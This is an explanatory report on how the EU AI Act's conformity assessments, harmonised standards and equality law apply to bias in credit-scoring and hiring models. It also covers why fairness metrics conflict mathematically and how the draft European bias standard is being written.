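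Finally, the company checks that its design and development process and its plan for monitoring the model after sale are consistent with the documentation. Annex VI does not require the people doing these checks to be independent of those who built the model, nor does it require anyone outside the company to look at the documentation.

The company then signs the EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the model in a public EU database. The declaration must name any harmonised standards the company relied on. It does not have to include test results, so a reader could learn that the company followed EN 18286 without learning about the gap between men and women.

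The first fairness evidence outsiders see will probably be in the instructions for use, which the company gives to the banks and, for credit scoring, must also put in the database. But the instructions may not reveal the gap in approval rates, because Article 13 gives the company room to leave out results by group. The fuller evidence is in the technical file, which the company must keep for ten years and hand over if an authority makes a reasoned request. By then, banks may have used the model on thousands of applicants.

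The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the model. A bank that makes a substantial modification itself, perhaps by retraining the model on its own customers' data, can become the provider and take over this duty. Since the Omnibus, the original company must generally give the bank the technical documentation it needs, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. This could help the bank find a bias that the original instructions did not mention.

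Many existing models will not go through this procedure. A company that lawfully put a model on the market before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. An employer or bank may therefore use an older product for years with no declaration under the Act and no technical file of the kind described above.

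### When a notified body checks the system

Of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, biometric systems are the only group that a notified body may have to assess. They include systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. In the Omnibus, the European Union added a list of codes describing what notified bodies may be designated to assess. The list has one code for each of these uses and none for hiring or credit scoring.

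Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, with access to the training, validation and testing data where necessary. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it can ask for more or run its own. For a face recognition system, it could compare error rates for people with lighter and darker skin before anyone buys the product. If the training data does not meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. After issuing a certificate, the notified body also audits the quality management system periodically.

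Assessment by a notified body gives an outsider access to fairness evidence much earlier than internal control does, but it does not establish how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. The notified body still has to interpret words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative".

Standards also affect who assesses biometric systems. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43* reproduces the rule that a provider must use a notified body if it has not applied the harmonised standard or has applied only part of it. The same applies if no harmonised standards or common specifications exist, or for any part of a standard that the Commission cited with a restriction. A provider that has applied the relevant standards in full may choose internal control instead. If the Commission cites more standards, outsiders could therefore examine fewer biometric systems before sale.

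Article 43 makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices generally follows the procedure in the law for that product. If that law lets a manufacturer skip outside assessment by following harmonised standards, the manufacturer can skip it only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Section 2, so EN 18286 alone would not be enough. For credit-scoring companies, a missing standard makes compliance harder to prove but does not require assessment by a notified body. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can require outside assessment for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider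 how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

### How an authority can challenge a compliant provider

The Act does not set out a separate procedure for rebutting the presumption. A market surveillance authority would usually rebut it during an evaluation under Article 79, which it must carry out if it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk, including a risk to fundamental rights. The authority checks the system against all the Act's requirements, including those that no standard covers.

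An authority can challenge a credit-scoring company that relies on a standard in several ways. It may find that the company did not follow the standard, for example by skipping a required test. It may find that the disputed duty is missing from Annex ZA, so the company never had a presumption on that point. Or it may accept that the company followed every relevant clause and show that the system fails the legal requirement anyway. This last challenge is the hardest to make in bias cases. If Article 10 requires "appropriate measures" and the company took the ones in a cited standard, the authority must explain why they were not appropriate for this model and these borrowers.

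The market surveillance authority can see the documentation and datasets used to develop the system, and can obtain the source code if its tests and audits have not settled the matter. A national equality body that finds the documentation insufficient can ask the authority to organise a technical test. The test could produce new evidence about the model's outputs, rather than another review of the company's own figures.

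If the authority finds a breach, it must order the company or the bank to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. It sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if another relevant product law requires it. If the company or the bank doesn't take adequate action, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must notify the Commission and the other member states. It must state in the notice whether the cause was a failure to meet the requirements or a shortcoming in the standard. Ministers asked for a similar distinction in the 1985 resolution.

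Article 82 goes further and lets an authority act when nobody has broken the Act. If an evaluation shows that a high-risk system complies but still presents a risk to fundamental rights, the authority must consult the public bodies that protect those rights and then require measures to remove the risk. For example, a credit model might pass its tests on national data but give unjustifiably low scores to Roma applicants in one region. The authority could act even if the company showed that it had followed a cited standard.

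Under Article 82, however, the authority has to decide for itself whether a system presents a risk, which is a weakness. EU product law defines such a risk partly by whether the potential harm exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's intended use. The authority then has to defend its decision to the Commission, which reviews whether the national measure was justified. An inspector can show that a toy is dangerous by fitting a part into the small-parts test cylinder, but to show that a credit model is unfair, the inspector has to choose what to compare and argue that the difference is too large. Nobody has yet tested these powers on hiring or lending software under the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027.

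The authority in charge also depends on the product. Financial supervisors will normally oversee banks' use of credit scoring. If a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose AI model, the Omnibus generally gives exclusive responsibility to the Commission's AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach can then send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act.

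### Does following a standard help in a discrimination case?

Suppose a bank uses the credit-scoring model and rejects a woman's loan application. She sues the bank for indirect sex discrimination. The bank can show that the company followed every relevant cited standard, but Article 40 gives no presumption that the bank complied with equality law. The AI Act's preamble also states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other EU or national laws.

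The equality directives have their own rule on proof, which favours the applicant. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the bank must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. The bank may therefore bear the burden of proof even if it followed a standard, whereas in a dispute over the AI Act, a company that follows a standard can leave the authority to prove a breach.

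The difference in approval rates, 70% for men and 62% for women, might shift the burden of proof to the bank if its own customers showed a similar pattern. A court would look at the size of the groups, the likely causes and whether the applicants were comparable. If the burden shifted, the bank could dispute the figures, show that its rule did not put women at a particular disadvantage, or offer an objective justification.

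A standard could help with that justification. Good records might show that the company tried several versions of the model and that those with smaller gaps predicted repayment much less accurately. But these records concern the model the company sold, whereas the bank has to justify its own rule, including the score below which it refuses a loan. A document showing that the company had a sound quality management system would help very little. In a case of direct discrimination, careful testing would not normally be a defence.

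Testing can also help the applicant, because a report the company prepared for its technical file might contain the difference she needs to show. This gives a cautious company some reason to test narrowly. But a bank with no useful tests may have no evidence to discharge the burden of proof once it shifts.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in the 1989 Danfoss case. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements under a system that its workers could not understand. A union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85% more than women on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. By analogy, an employer that uses an opaque AI tool to set pay or choose staff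 should not benefit from being unable to explain it. However, the case concerned equal pay, and courts might apply it less readily to lending.

The applicant still needs enough facts to establish a presumption of discrimination. In the Meister case of 2012, the Court held that a rejected job applicant had no right under the equality directives to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, even though she plausibly claimed to meet the job's requirements. But a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies, but not individual applicants, access to an AI provider's technical file. These bodies must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, so they may not be free to pass a damaging test report directly to the applicant.

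Her claim would normally be against the bank or employer that made the decision. Suing the software company would be harder because it usually has no direct relationship with her. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped people obtain evidence and prove that an AI provider's fault caused their loss, including in some discrimination cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harms such as injury and damage to property. Its preamble says that discrimination alone does not create liability, so a woman who loses a loan because of a biased credit model cannot use the directive to claim compensation from the company that built it.

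## Can fairness be written as a pass-or-fail test?

A standards committee can turn any fairness metric into a pass-or-fail test by choosing which groups to compare and setting the largest difference it will accept. Two auditors with the same data would then get the same result, as two laboratories do when they test a toy with the small-parts cylinder. But a pass would show only that the system met the limit for that metric. When groups differ in how often their members default on loans or succeed in jobs, a system that passes one reasonable test usually must fail another. EU courts have set no fixed threshold at which a difference becomes unlawful, so the committee could not copy its limit from case law.

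### Metrics for comparing two groups

Suppose a bank's credit model flags applicants as likely to default, and the bank refuses everyone it flags. Group A has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would default. The model flags 400 of these, plus 100 people who would have repaid. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 would default. The model flags 160 of these, plus 40 people who would have repaid.

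Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would default, F = 1 that the model flags her, and S her risk score. P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) is then the share of group A's good payers whom the model flags. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the common metrics for tools that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Applied to lending, they are:

- Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity: P(F = 1 | A) = P(F = 1 | B). The bank refuses the same share of each group.
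- Equal false positive rates: P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, B). The bank refuses the same share of each group's good payers.
- Equal false negative rates: P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, B). The bank approves the same share of each group's future defaulters.
- Equal precision, also called predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, B). The same share of flagged applicants would default.
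- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B) for every score s. Applicants with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to.

For the bank's model, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the bank refuses | 50% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Approved applicants who default | 20% | 5% |

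The bank can truthfully report that its model is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of defaulters in each, but the bank is also four times as likely to refuse a reliable borrower from group A as one from group B. The flag alone is not calibrated, because an unflagged applicant from group A is four times as likely to default as one from group B (last row).

Conditional demographic disparity compares a protected group's share of refused applicants (D) with its share of approved applicants (V), counting only applicants who share some relevant characteristic r. There is a disparity when D > V. Among all the bank's applicants, without conditioning on r, group A makes up 71% of refusals (500 of 700) and 38% of approvals (500 of 1,300).

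*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) uses a study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley to show what the condition adds. The university admitted 44% of men and 35% of women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In data from six departments, women made up 46% of rejected applicants and 32% of admitted ones. After weighting by department, the figures were 40% and 42%, so the disparity against women disappeared.

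That clears the university only if it was fair to control for department. A bank could similarly control for part-time work. If its model gives part-time workers lower scores, comparing women only with men who work the same hours may remove the disparity from the statistics. But scoring part-time workers lower is the rule that a woman would challenge as indirect discrimination.

### Why good payers in group A fare worse

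The gap in false positive rates follows from the other figures. Let p be the share of a group's N applicants who would default, known as the base rate. The group has pN defaulters, and the model catches a share of them equal to one minus the false negative rate (FNR). The number of true positives is therefore:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct, TP/(TP + FP). Rearranging this gives the number of false positives:

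FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the number of good payers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. Only the first factor, the odds of default, differs between the groups. It is four times as high for group A, so group A's false positive rate is four times as high too.

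The bank could close the gap in false positive rates, but only by changing something else. It could cut group A's rate to 5% and keep precision at 80%, but the model would then catch only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters. It could instead refuse 160 good payers in group B rather than 40. That would equalise both error rates without helping anyone in group A, and precision in group B would fall to 50%. The most attractive option is to build a better model for group A, one that catches the same 400 defaulters and wrongly flags only 25 people. The bank would need better information about group A's applicants to do this, and precision would still become unequal, at 94% in group A and 80% in group B.

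Chouldechova used this formula to show that when base rates differ between groups, a tool with equal precision cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The formula allows one exception, a tool that never wrongly flags anyone.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used by American courts. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally precise for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Chouldechova found that 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. With base rates that far apart, ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the metric each had chosen.

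### How general is the conflict?

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. Their first condition is that scores are calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that 30% of the people in that group with a score of 30% are positive cases. The other two are that positive cases have the same average score in both groups, and that negative cases do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies to any method of scoring, including a loan officer's judgement.

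Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that even pairs of fairness conditions conflict. They consider independence (both groups have the same distribution of scores), separation (both groups have the same distribution of scores among people with the same outcome) and sufficiency (each score means the same thing in both groups). When base rates differ between the groups, no useful score can satisfy any two of these conditions unless it predicts perfectly.

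According to the theorem in their title, as long as two groups' data differ in any way, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still violate some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. This applies to any standard that is a finite list of criteria, but it matters less because the theorem defines fairness so strictly that any difference between the groups' data counts against it. EU law does not require women's and men's loan applications to be statistically identical, and a committee could check every item on a short list of legally relevant differences. In the COMPAS data, the difference left after only two criteria was too small to measure, although Matsui Smola and Smola chose those criteria mathematically, and a regulator might not have picked them.

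All these results take the base rates as given, and in lending they are hard to know. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot calculate its false positive rate from its own decisions. It can observe only its refusal rates and the defaults among people it approved. A provider that tests on past loans has a similar gap, because earlier lenders refused some applicants. The recorded base rate may also reflect earlier unfairness. For example, if lenders charged group A higher interest, some of its members may have defaulted as a result.

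### How the Court of Justice treats numbers

In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule under which only employees with two years' service could claim compensation for unfair dismissal. In the workforce, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women could comply. But it added that a smaller gap might be enough if it had persisted for a long time.

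A bank that approves 70% of men and 62% of women has almost the same gap as in *Seymour-Smith*, but it could not safely conclude that its model is lawful. The figures in that case also look worse when failure rates are compared. 31.1% of women failed to qualify, against 22.6% of men, so women were 38% more likely to fail. A committee that wanted to borrow a threshold from the case would first have to choose whether to compare success rates or failure rates.

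The Court uses different measures in other judgments. Wachter and colleagues list cases on part-time work in which the Court found that a presumption of discrimination arose when women made up 80%, 87% or 87.9% of the disadvantaged group. In another case, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, suggested that 60% would probably be too low. More often the Court uses phrases such as "far more" or "considerably more". American regulators have a rule of thumb for suspicious differences in hiring, but EU law has no equivalent.

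Looking only at the disadvantaged group can also fail minorities. Suppose the bank had only 100 applicants from group A, refused half of them as before, and still refused 200 of group B's 1,000. Group A would make up 20% of all refusals, well short of a majority, although its members would still be two and a half times as likely as group B's to be refused. Wachter and colleagues argue that this way of counting survived because the early cases concerned women, who are about half the population. They prefer the fuller method that the Court recommended in *Seymour-Smith*, which compares the proportions of men who can and cannot meet a requirement with the same proportions for women.

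The Court also decides which population to count. It rejected figures on part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to the whole of Germany, but used figures on Bavarian civil servants for a rule that covered only them. A company that sells one hiring tool to employers in 20 countries cannot know which population a court would choose. It may also struggle to choose which groups to compare. In *Jyske Finans*, a lender had asked a customer born outside the EU for extra identification, and the Court refused to treat country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin. A provider that tests for ethnic bias by comparing applicants by birthplace might therefore produce figures that a court considers irrelevant.

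*CHEZ* (2015) shows that a case may depend very little on rates. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, but less than two metres above the ground elsewhere. The company said it did this because people in the district had tampered with meters. The Court held that a particular disadvantage did not have to be especially serious or obvious. It left the national court to decide whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way, and whether the practice was disproportionate, given that it offended residents and kept them from reading their own meters. Counting the high meters would have been easy, but the national court could not have answered either question that way.

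### The argument that fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues conclude from the case law that a test for discrimination in Europe cannot be fully automated, and arguably should not be. They note that a court has to decide how far the disputed rule reaches, who is disadvantaged, whom to compare them with, whether the harm is serious and widespread enough, what evidence to admit, and whether the rule is justified. EU directives leave these questions open so that courts can take account of the facts and of conditions in each country. A developer who writes a metric and a threshold into software has to answer them in advance, and is therefore making political choices that, Wachter and colleagues argue, only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to make.

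They think courts will need to use more statistics, even though they cannot decide a case on statistics alone. Judges have often relied on common sense, which worked when the disputed rule was, say, a ban on beards. Common sense is much less useful when a model combines hundreds of harmless-looking facts, and a rejected applicant may not even suspect that the model treated her differently.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, reach a similar view by examining particular systems. A developer who asks what value of a metric would comply with the law will usually hear some version of "it depends". One of their examples is a recruitment tool that Amazon was developing in 2017, which marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team. They point out that the tool was not necessarily less accurate for women. It had learned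 from a company that mostly hired men for technical jobs, so it could predict the company's past choices well for both sexes, and might have passed a test for equal accuracy, while still repeating those choices.

Weerts and colleagues also argue that two gaps of the same size can have different legal meanings. *YS v NK* concerned an Austrian measure that cut large pensions, most of which belonged to men. The Advocate General thought that any greater effect on men would merely reflect their higher earnings, and that a measure needed less justification if it did not worsen existing inequality. On this reasoning, a gap that adds to a group's existing disadvantage would need stronger justification than an equal gap that does not. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the Court does not follow this principle consistently, so a standard could not safely rely on it.

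These arguments are convincing against any tool that claims to certify a system as non-discriminatory, but less so against a limited product test. Nobody derived the diameter of the small-parts cylinder from court judgments about injured children, and a toy that passes can still be dangerous in other ways. Legislators could likewise set a maximum difference in false positive rates for credit models as a minimum requirement, and leave discrimination claims to the courts. Neither the mathematics nor the case law rules out such a limit. It might block some lawful models and let through some unlawful ones, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often it happens and on who had the authority to set the limit.

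### Can tolerances solve the problem?

Nobody expects two groups to have exactly equal results, so a standard would allow some difference, as engineers do with physical measurements. But approximate fairness conditions also conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately meet their three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal.

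Matsui Smola and Smola give a formula for the price. For a yes-or-no decision, it says:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of defaulters the model catches, so TPR − FPR measures how well it tells defaulters from good payers. In the credit example, this is 0.60 for group A and 0.75 for group B, and the base rates differ by 0.30. Suppose a standard allowed a gap of five percentage points in selection rates and another five in error rates. The left side of the formula could then be at most 0.10, which would limit TPR − FPR to 0.33 in either group. The model would lose about half its ability to tell defaulters from good payers. If the default rates were 22% and 20%, the same tolerances would not require any such loss, because even a perfect model could meet them.

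Tolerances therefore work well for groups with similar base rates and badly for groups whose base rates differ a lot, which are often the groups that most worry regulators. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) similarly distinguishes pairs of metrics that are strictly incompatible, pairs that a system can satisfy only with unacceptably poor results, and pairs that it can satisfy with good results. Whether a system can combine equal selection rates and equal precision with good results depends on the base rates. If the bank refused 200 people in each group with 80% precision, it would catch 80% of group B's defaulters but only 32% of group A's. If the default rates were 22% in group A and 20% in group B, it would catch 73% of group A's defaulters and 80% of group B's, which a bank might well accept.

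A tolerance also needs rules about sample size. If a test includes only 40 good payers from a small ethnic group, each wrong refusal moves the false positive rate by 2.5 points, so two people can decide whether the system meets a five-point limit. With millions of applicants, as Wachter and colleagues point out, a difference too small to matter to anyone can still be statistically significant. A committee can write rules for both cases, but justifying a limit of five points rather than three or ten is harder, because no accident data can show that the committee chose the wrong one.

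### Choosing one metric for each use

If a standard required only one metric, most of the mathematical conflict would go away. Several researchers suggest choosing the metric according to what the system does. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) offers such a guide and lists pairs of metrics that conflict. Chouldechova thinks equal selection rates suit jobs and university admissions but are hard to defend for predictions of reoffending. Matsui Smola and Smola similarly suggest selection rates could take priority in hiring, and error rates in the criminal courts.

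There are also reasons to reject some metrics. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a work of philosophy, opposes equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One problem is that the rate depends on who applies as well as on how the model treats them. If 500 more people from group A applied, all so safe that the model approved them, the group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10%. The bank could therefore improve its result by advertising to wealthier members of group A, without changing its decision about anyone.

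Lending shows why it is difficult to choose a fairness measure according to a system's use. The bank cares about precision, because a wrong refusal loses it a customer. Reliable borrowers care about false positives. An equality body may look first at refusal rates, because it can measure them without knowing who would have repaid and they resemble the figures that courts have used. Each concern is reasonable, and knowing that the system is used for credit scoring is not enough to decide which should take priority.

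An experiment by Roy and colleagues shows how much a model's predictions depend on the choice of fairness constraint. They trained three models to predict which people in an American census dataset had high incomes, each with a different constraint. The first had to identify high earners equally well among women and men, and did so, but it still predicted high incomes for far more men. The second had to predict high incomes for similar shares of women and men, and did so for 26% of women and 28% of men. The third aimed for similar shares within each occupation, and the figures were 24% and 28%. The third model narrowed the gap between the sexes but left a much larger one between wealthier women and other women. It predicted high incomes for 86% of women in the top 5% for capital gains, a rough proxy for wealth, compared with 22% of other women.

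The reply succeeds for a narrow standard with a well-defined use, a known group and a public reason for its metric. It would be hard to apply in a general standard for every high-risk system. It could also do harm if providers stopped looking at anything they were not required to measure.

### Metric shopping

The bank's model shows how easily a provider can do what Meding calls "fairness hacking" and pick a metric that its product passes. The provider could truthfully report that precision and false negative rates are the same for all groups, even though false positive rates or refusals would give a bad result.

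A provider could also exploit choices other than the metric. It could condition on a characteristic that hides the disparity, as with part-time work, or draw the test applicants from a population with few people near the cut-off. Wachter and colleagues describe a "divide and conquer" tactic, in which a company splits women into ethnic subgroups so small that none makes up a majority of the people who lose out. An honest investigator could use the same method to find discrimination against, say, older disabled women. But anyone who searches enough subgroups will also find differences due to chance, so running many tests does not guarantee a careful investigation.

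Article 9 requires providers to define their metrics before testing, but this does little to stop them from choosing a metric they expect to pass. Most developers run many informal tests while they build a model, so they may already know which metric it will pass when they write down the official one.

A standard could make it harder for providers to choose whichever metric flatters their system by requiring them to report raw counts. For a yes-or-no decision with known outcomes, four numbers per group (correct and incorrect flags, correct and incorrect approvals) are enough to calculate selection rates, precision and both error rates. A provider could still argue that its preferred metric matters most, but an auditor could calculate the others. The standard would also have to specify the groups and the test population, or require providers to justify their choices, because even complete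 counts would be of little use if they covered the wrong people.

### Using a test as evidence

Wachter and colleagues propose conditional demographic disparity as a baseline measure. It would give courts, regulators and companies the same summary figures, which show the size of any difference without producing a pass or a fail. A judge would still decide which conditions were reasonable and how large a difference was too large. The measure can be calculated without knowing who would have repaid, which is a practical advantage, but it requires data on protected characteristics that many companies lack.

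This reply fits EU law better than the other two, because equality cases already treat statistics as one kind of evidence among several. In 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered a complaint by a student whose university used face recognition in online exams. The software often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. Weerts and colleagues report that the Institute found her experience, together with scientific research on face recognition in general, enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, even without an error rate for that product. In 2023, the Institute accepted the university's evidence that the software had not disadvantaged her. A good test report from the provider could have helped either side much earlier.

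A measurement used as evidence can also have a threshold, if crossing it leads to an investigation rather than a ban. For example, when refusal rates differ between groups by more than five percentage points, a standard could require a credit provider to explain the difference, look for a less harmful version of the model, and record what it found. An auditor could then pass or fail the provider on whether it had taken these steps. The search for a less harmful model would also link the measurement to the legal question of justification, since a company must use a less discriminatory alternative if it would achieve the same legitimate aim.

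The weakness of this approach is that the outcome depends on the quality of the explanation. Weerts and colleagues expect that a court could accept a model's accuracy on a test set as a justification. They warn that such accuracy proves little if the test data contains the same distorted judgements as the training data, or if conditions have changed since the test. A company that assesses itself may also stop investigating when a difference is below the threshold, which would make the threshold a pass-or-fail test in practice.

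### When there is no single output to compare

All these metrics need an output that an auditor can count, such as a refusal or a score. Large language models often do not provide one. A recruiter might ask a model to summarise 50 CVs, suggest interview questions or draft a rejection letter. If the summaries of women's CVs mention teamwork more often and technical achievements less often, the model may be biased, but the auditor has no false positive rate to calculate. An auditor could swap the names on otherwise identical CVs and compare the summaries, but would first have to decide which differences in wording matter.

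Meding notes that a language model's use is usually not defined in advance, and that researchers are divided. Some apply the classical fairness metrics by giving the model a classification task. An auditor could, for example, ask it to accept or reject each applicant and count the decisions. But the results would apply only to that task and that wording of the request, and a recruiter might ask for summaries instead. Other researchers, according to Meding, argue that language models cannot produce fair outcomes at all.

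Providers cannot avoid the problem by removing bias from a general model once. Matsui Smola and Smola show that, when base rates differ, removing group differences from data, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes all its predictive value. They add that developers often reuse learned features for unforeseen tasks, and cite earlier work showing that no features can both allow accurate predictions and be fair for every task.

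Fairness is easier to test once a company builds a product with a fixed purpose. If it sells a language model as a tool that ranks applicants for interview, an auditor can compare who reaches the shortlist, run the same CVs several times to see how much the ranking varies, and repeat the test when the company changes its instructions to the model. If the tool only writes summaries, the recruiter makes the choice, so a fairness test would have to include recruiters. The provider would need to show them different versions of the same CV and record whom they invite, which would measure the recruiters' biases along with the model's.

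## What would the European bias standard check?

The European standard on bias would probably check how a provider looks for bias, what it measures and how it responds to the results. It probably won't set a single maximum difference between groups for every high-risk system. The standard, prEN 18283, is still a draft that CEN and CENELEC have not yet approved. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, the standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so a company might have some say in what counts as a fault in its own product.

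JTC 21 keeps its working papers confidential, and national standards bodies sell the drafts once they go out for comment. The public knows about the bias draft mainly from its scope, the committee's newsletter and an outline one of the drafters presented in June 2025.

### Three drafts share the work

A company that sells a credit-scoring model would need at least three of the committee's standards to deal with bias: prEN 18283, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18228 on risk management. A presentation in a Council of the EU document describes the risk management standard as foundational and the other two as supplements for specific parts of the Commission's request.

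StandICT.eu's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI* summarises the dataset draft as defining metrics and methods for assessing whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. An auditor could use them to check whether the company's loan records include enough borrowers over 60, or to count the records that show a default that never happened. The draft also covers annotations, which are labels that people add to data, such as a loan officer's note that a borrower was a good risk. It refers the company to the bias draft for removing bias from records or labels.

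James Davenport of the University of Bath leads the working group that writes both texts. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists the bias draft's chapters as of June 2025. They describe how bias appears in systems and datasets, give examples, set requirements for managing bias, explain how to assess it, and specify methods for reducing bias or its impact. A company might reduce bias by correcting false default records, and reduce its impact by adjusting a model trained on records it cannot correct.

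Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the heading "Measures of bias" two months before the Commission's deadline for the finished standards. That section would specify what an auditor should calculate. The headings on reducing bias and its impact mention only raw data and annotations, although the published scope also covers bias caused by an algorithm's design. For example, if a lender's developers train a model to predict which customers will be most profitable, it may give low scores to reliable borrowers who repay early. Correcting the records would not fix this, because the developers chose the wrong thing to predict.

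The working group was also not writing rules on when a company may use sensitive data to find bias. Davenport explained that the AI Act permits this use but does not require it, and that the committee had little earlier work or specific knowledge to draw on. He asked how anyone could standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary". A company might therefore learn from the final standard how to measure ethnic bias in lending, but get no help deciding whether it may process data on borrowers' ethnicity.

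In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the drafters aimed to send the bias and dataset texts to the Commission by 15 June, having just reviewed both in a three-day workshop in Delft. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) now offers an English version of the bias draft dated November 2026, which suggests that the text has reached the enquiry or is about to. The risk management draft is further ahead. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists public comment on it in Germany as scheduled for 11 September to 11 November. The committee can still change all three texts in response to comments.

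### How the risk draft handles acceptable risk

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, someone must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For this judgement, the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it does not specify what level is acceptable.

The provider starts with the system's intended purpose and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause, and compares the result with its own criteria. If the risk is too high, the provider takes measures to control it, checks that they work and evaluates the remaining risk. For the credit company, one hazard might be that its records contain few part-time workers who repaid their loans. The model could then underrate such people, and the harm would be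 refusing a loan to a reliable borrower.

An auditor could ask for the company's criteria, its reasons for them, its test plan and its results. But a lenient company and a strict one could both have objective criteria. The draft has an annex on setting criteria for interference with fundamental rights and another on the evidence for choosing them. Both annexes are "informative", meaning they offer guidance but create no duties.

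Probability and severity also suit some harms better than others. A toy maker can estimate how often a part will break off and what would happen if a child swallowed it. With a credit model, the probability that any particular applicant will be refused a loan because of bias may be tiny, but across 100,000 applications it is almost certain to happen to somebody. A provider that assesses the risk to each applicant separately could call it negligible. A good standard would require the provider to look at the whole group, because it could not find discrimination otherwise.

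### What the Commission asked for

The two-sentence section on data in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for specifications that cover "all elements" of Article 10. Those elements include the duties to look for bias and to take appropriate measures against it, though the section itself does not mention bias.

The Commission's 2023 request was more explicit, calling for procedures to deal with biases and the "potential for proxy discrimination" (quoted in Davis and Schmidt, *Standardised bias?*, 2025). Proxy discrimination is discrimination through a factor that stands in for a protected characteristic, such as postcodes that closely match ethnicity. The Commission has since rewritten the request to match the final text of the Act, and the drafters no longer have an express instruction to address proxies. Proxies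 probably remain within the request's scope, because Article 10 covers any bias likely to lead to prohibited discrimination.

The Commission was more demanding about accuracy than about fairness. It wants standards that require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics. Where justified, the standards must also set metrics for particular types of system and suitable levels to measure them against. A committee could use that instruction to set a minimum accuracy level for credit models. The request contains no equivalent instruction to set a fairness metric or a maximum difference between groups.

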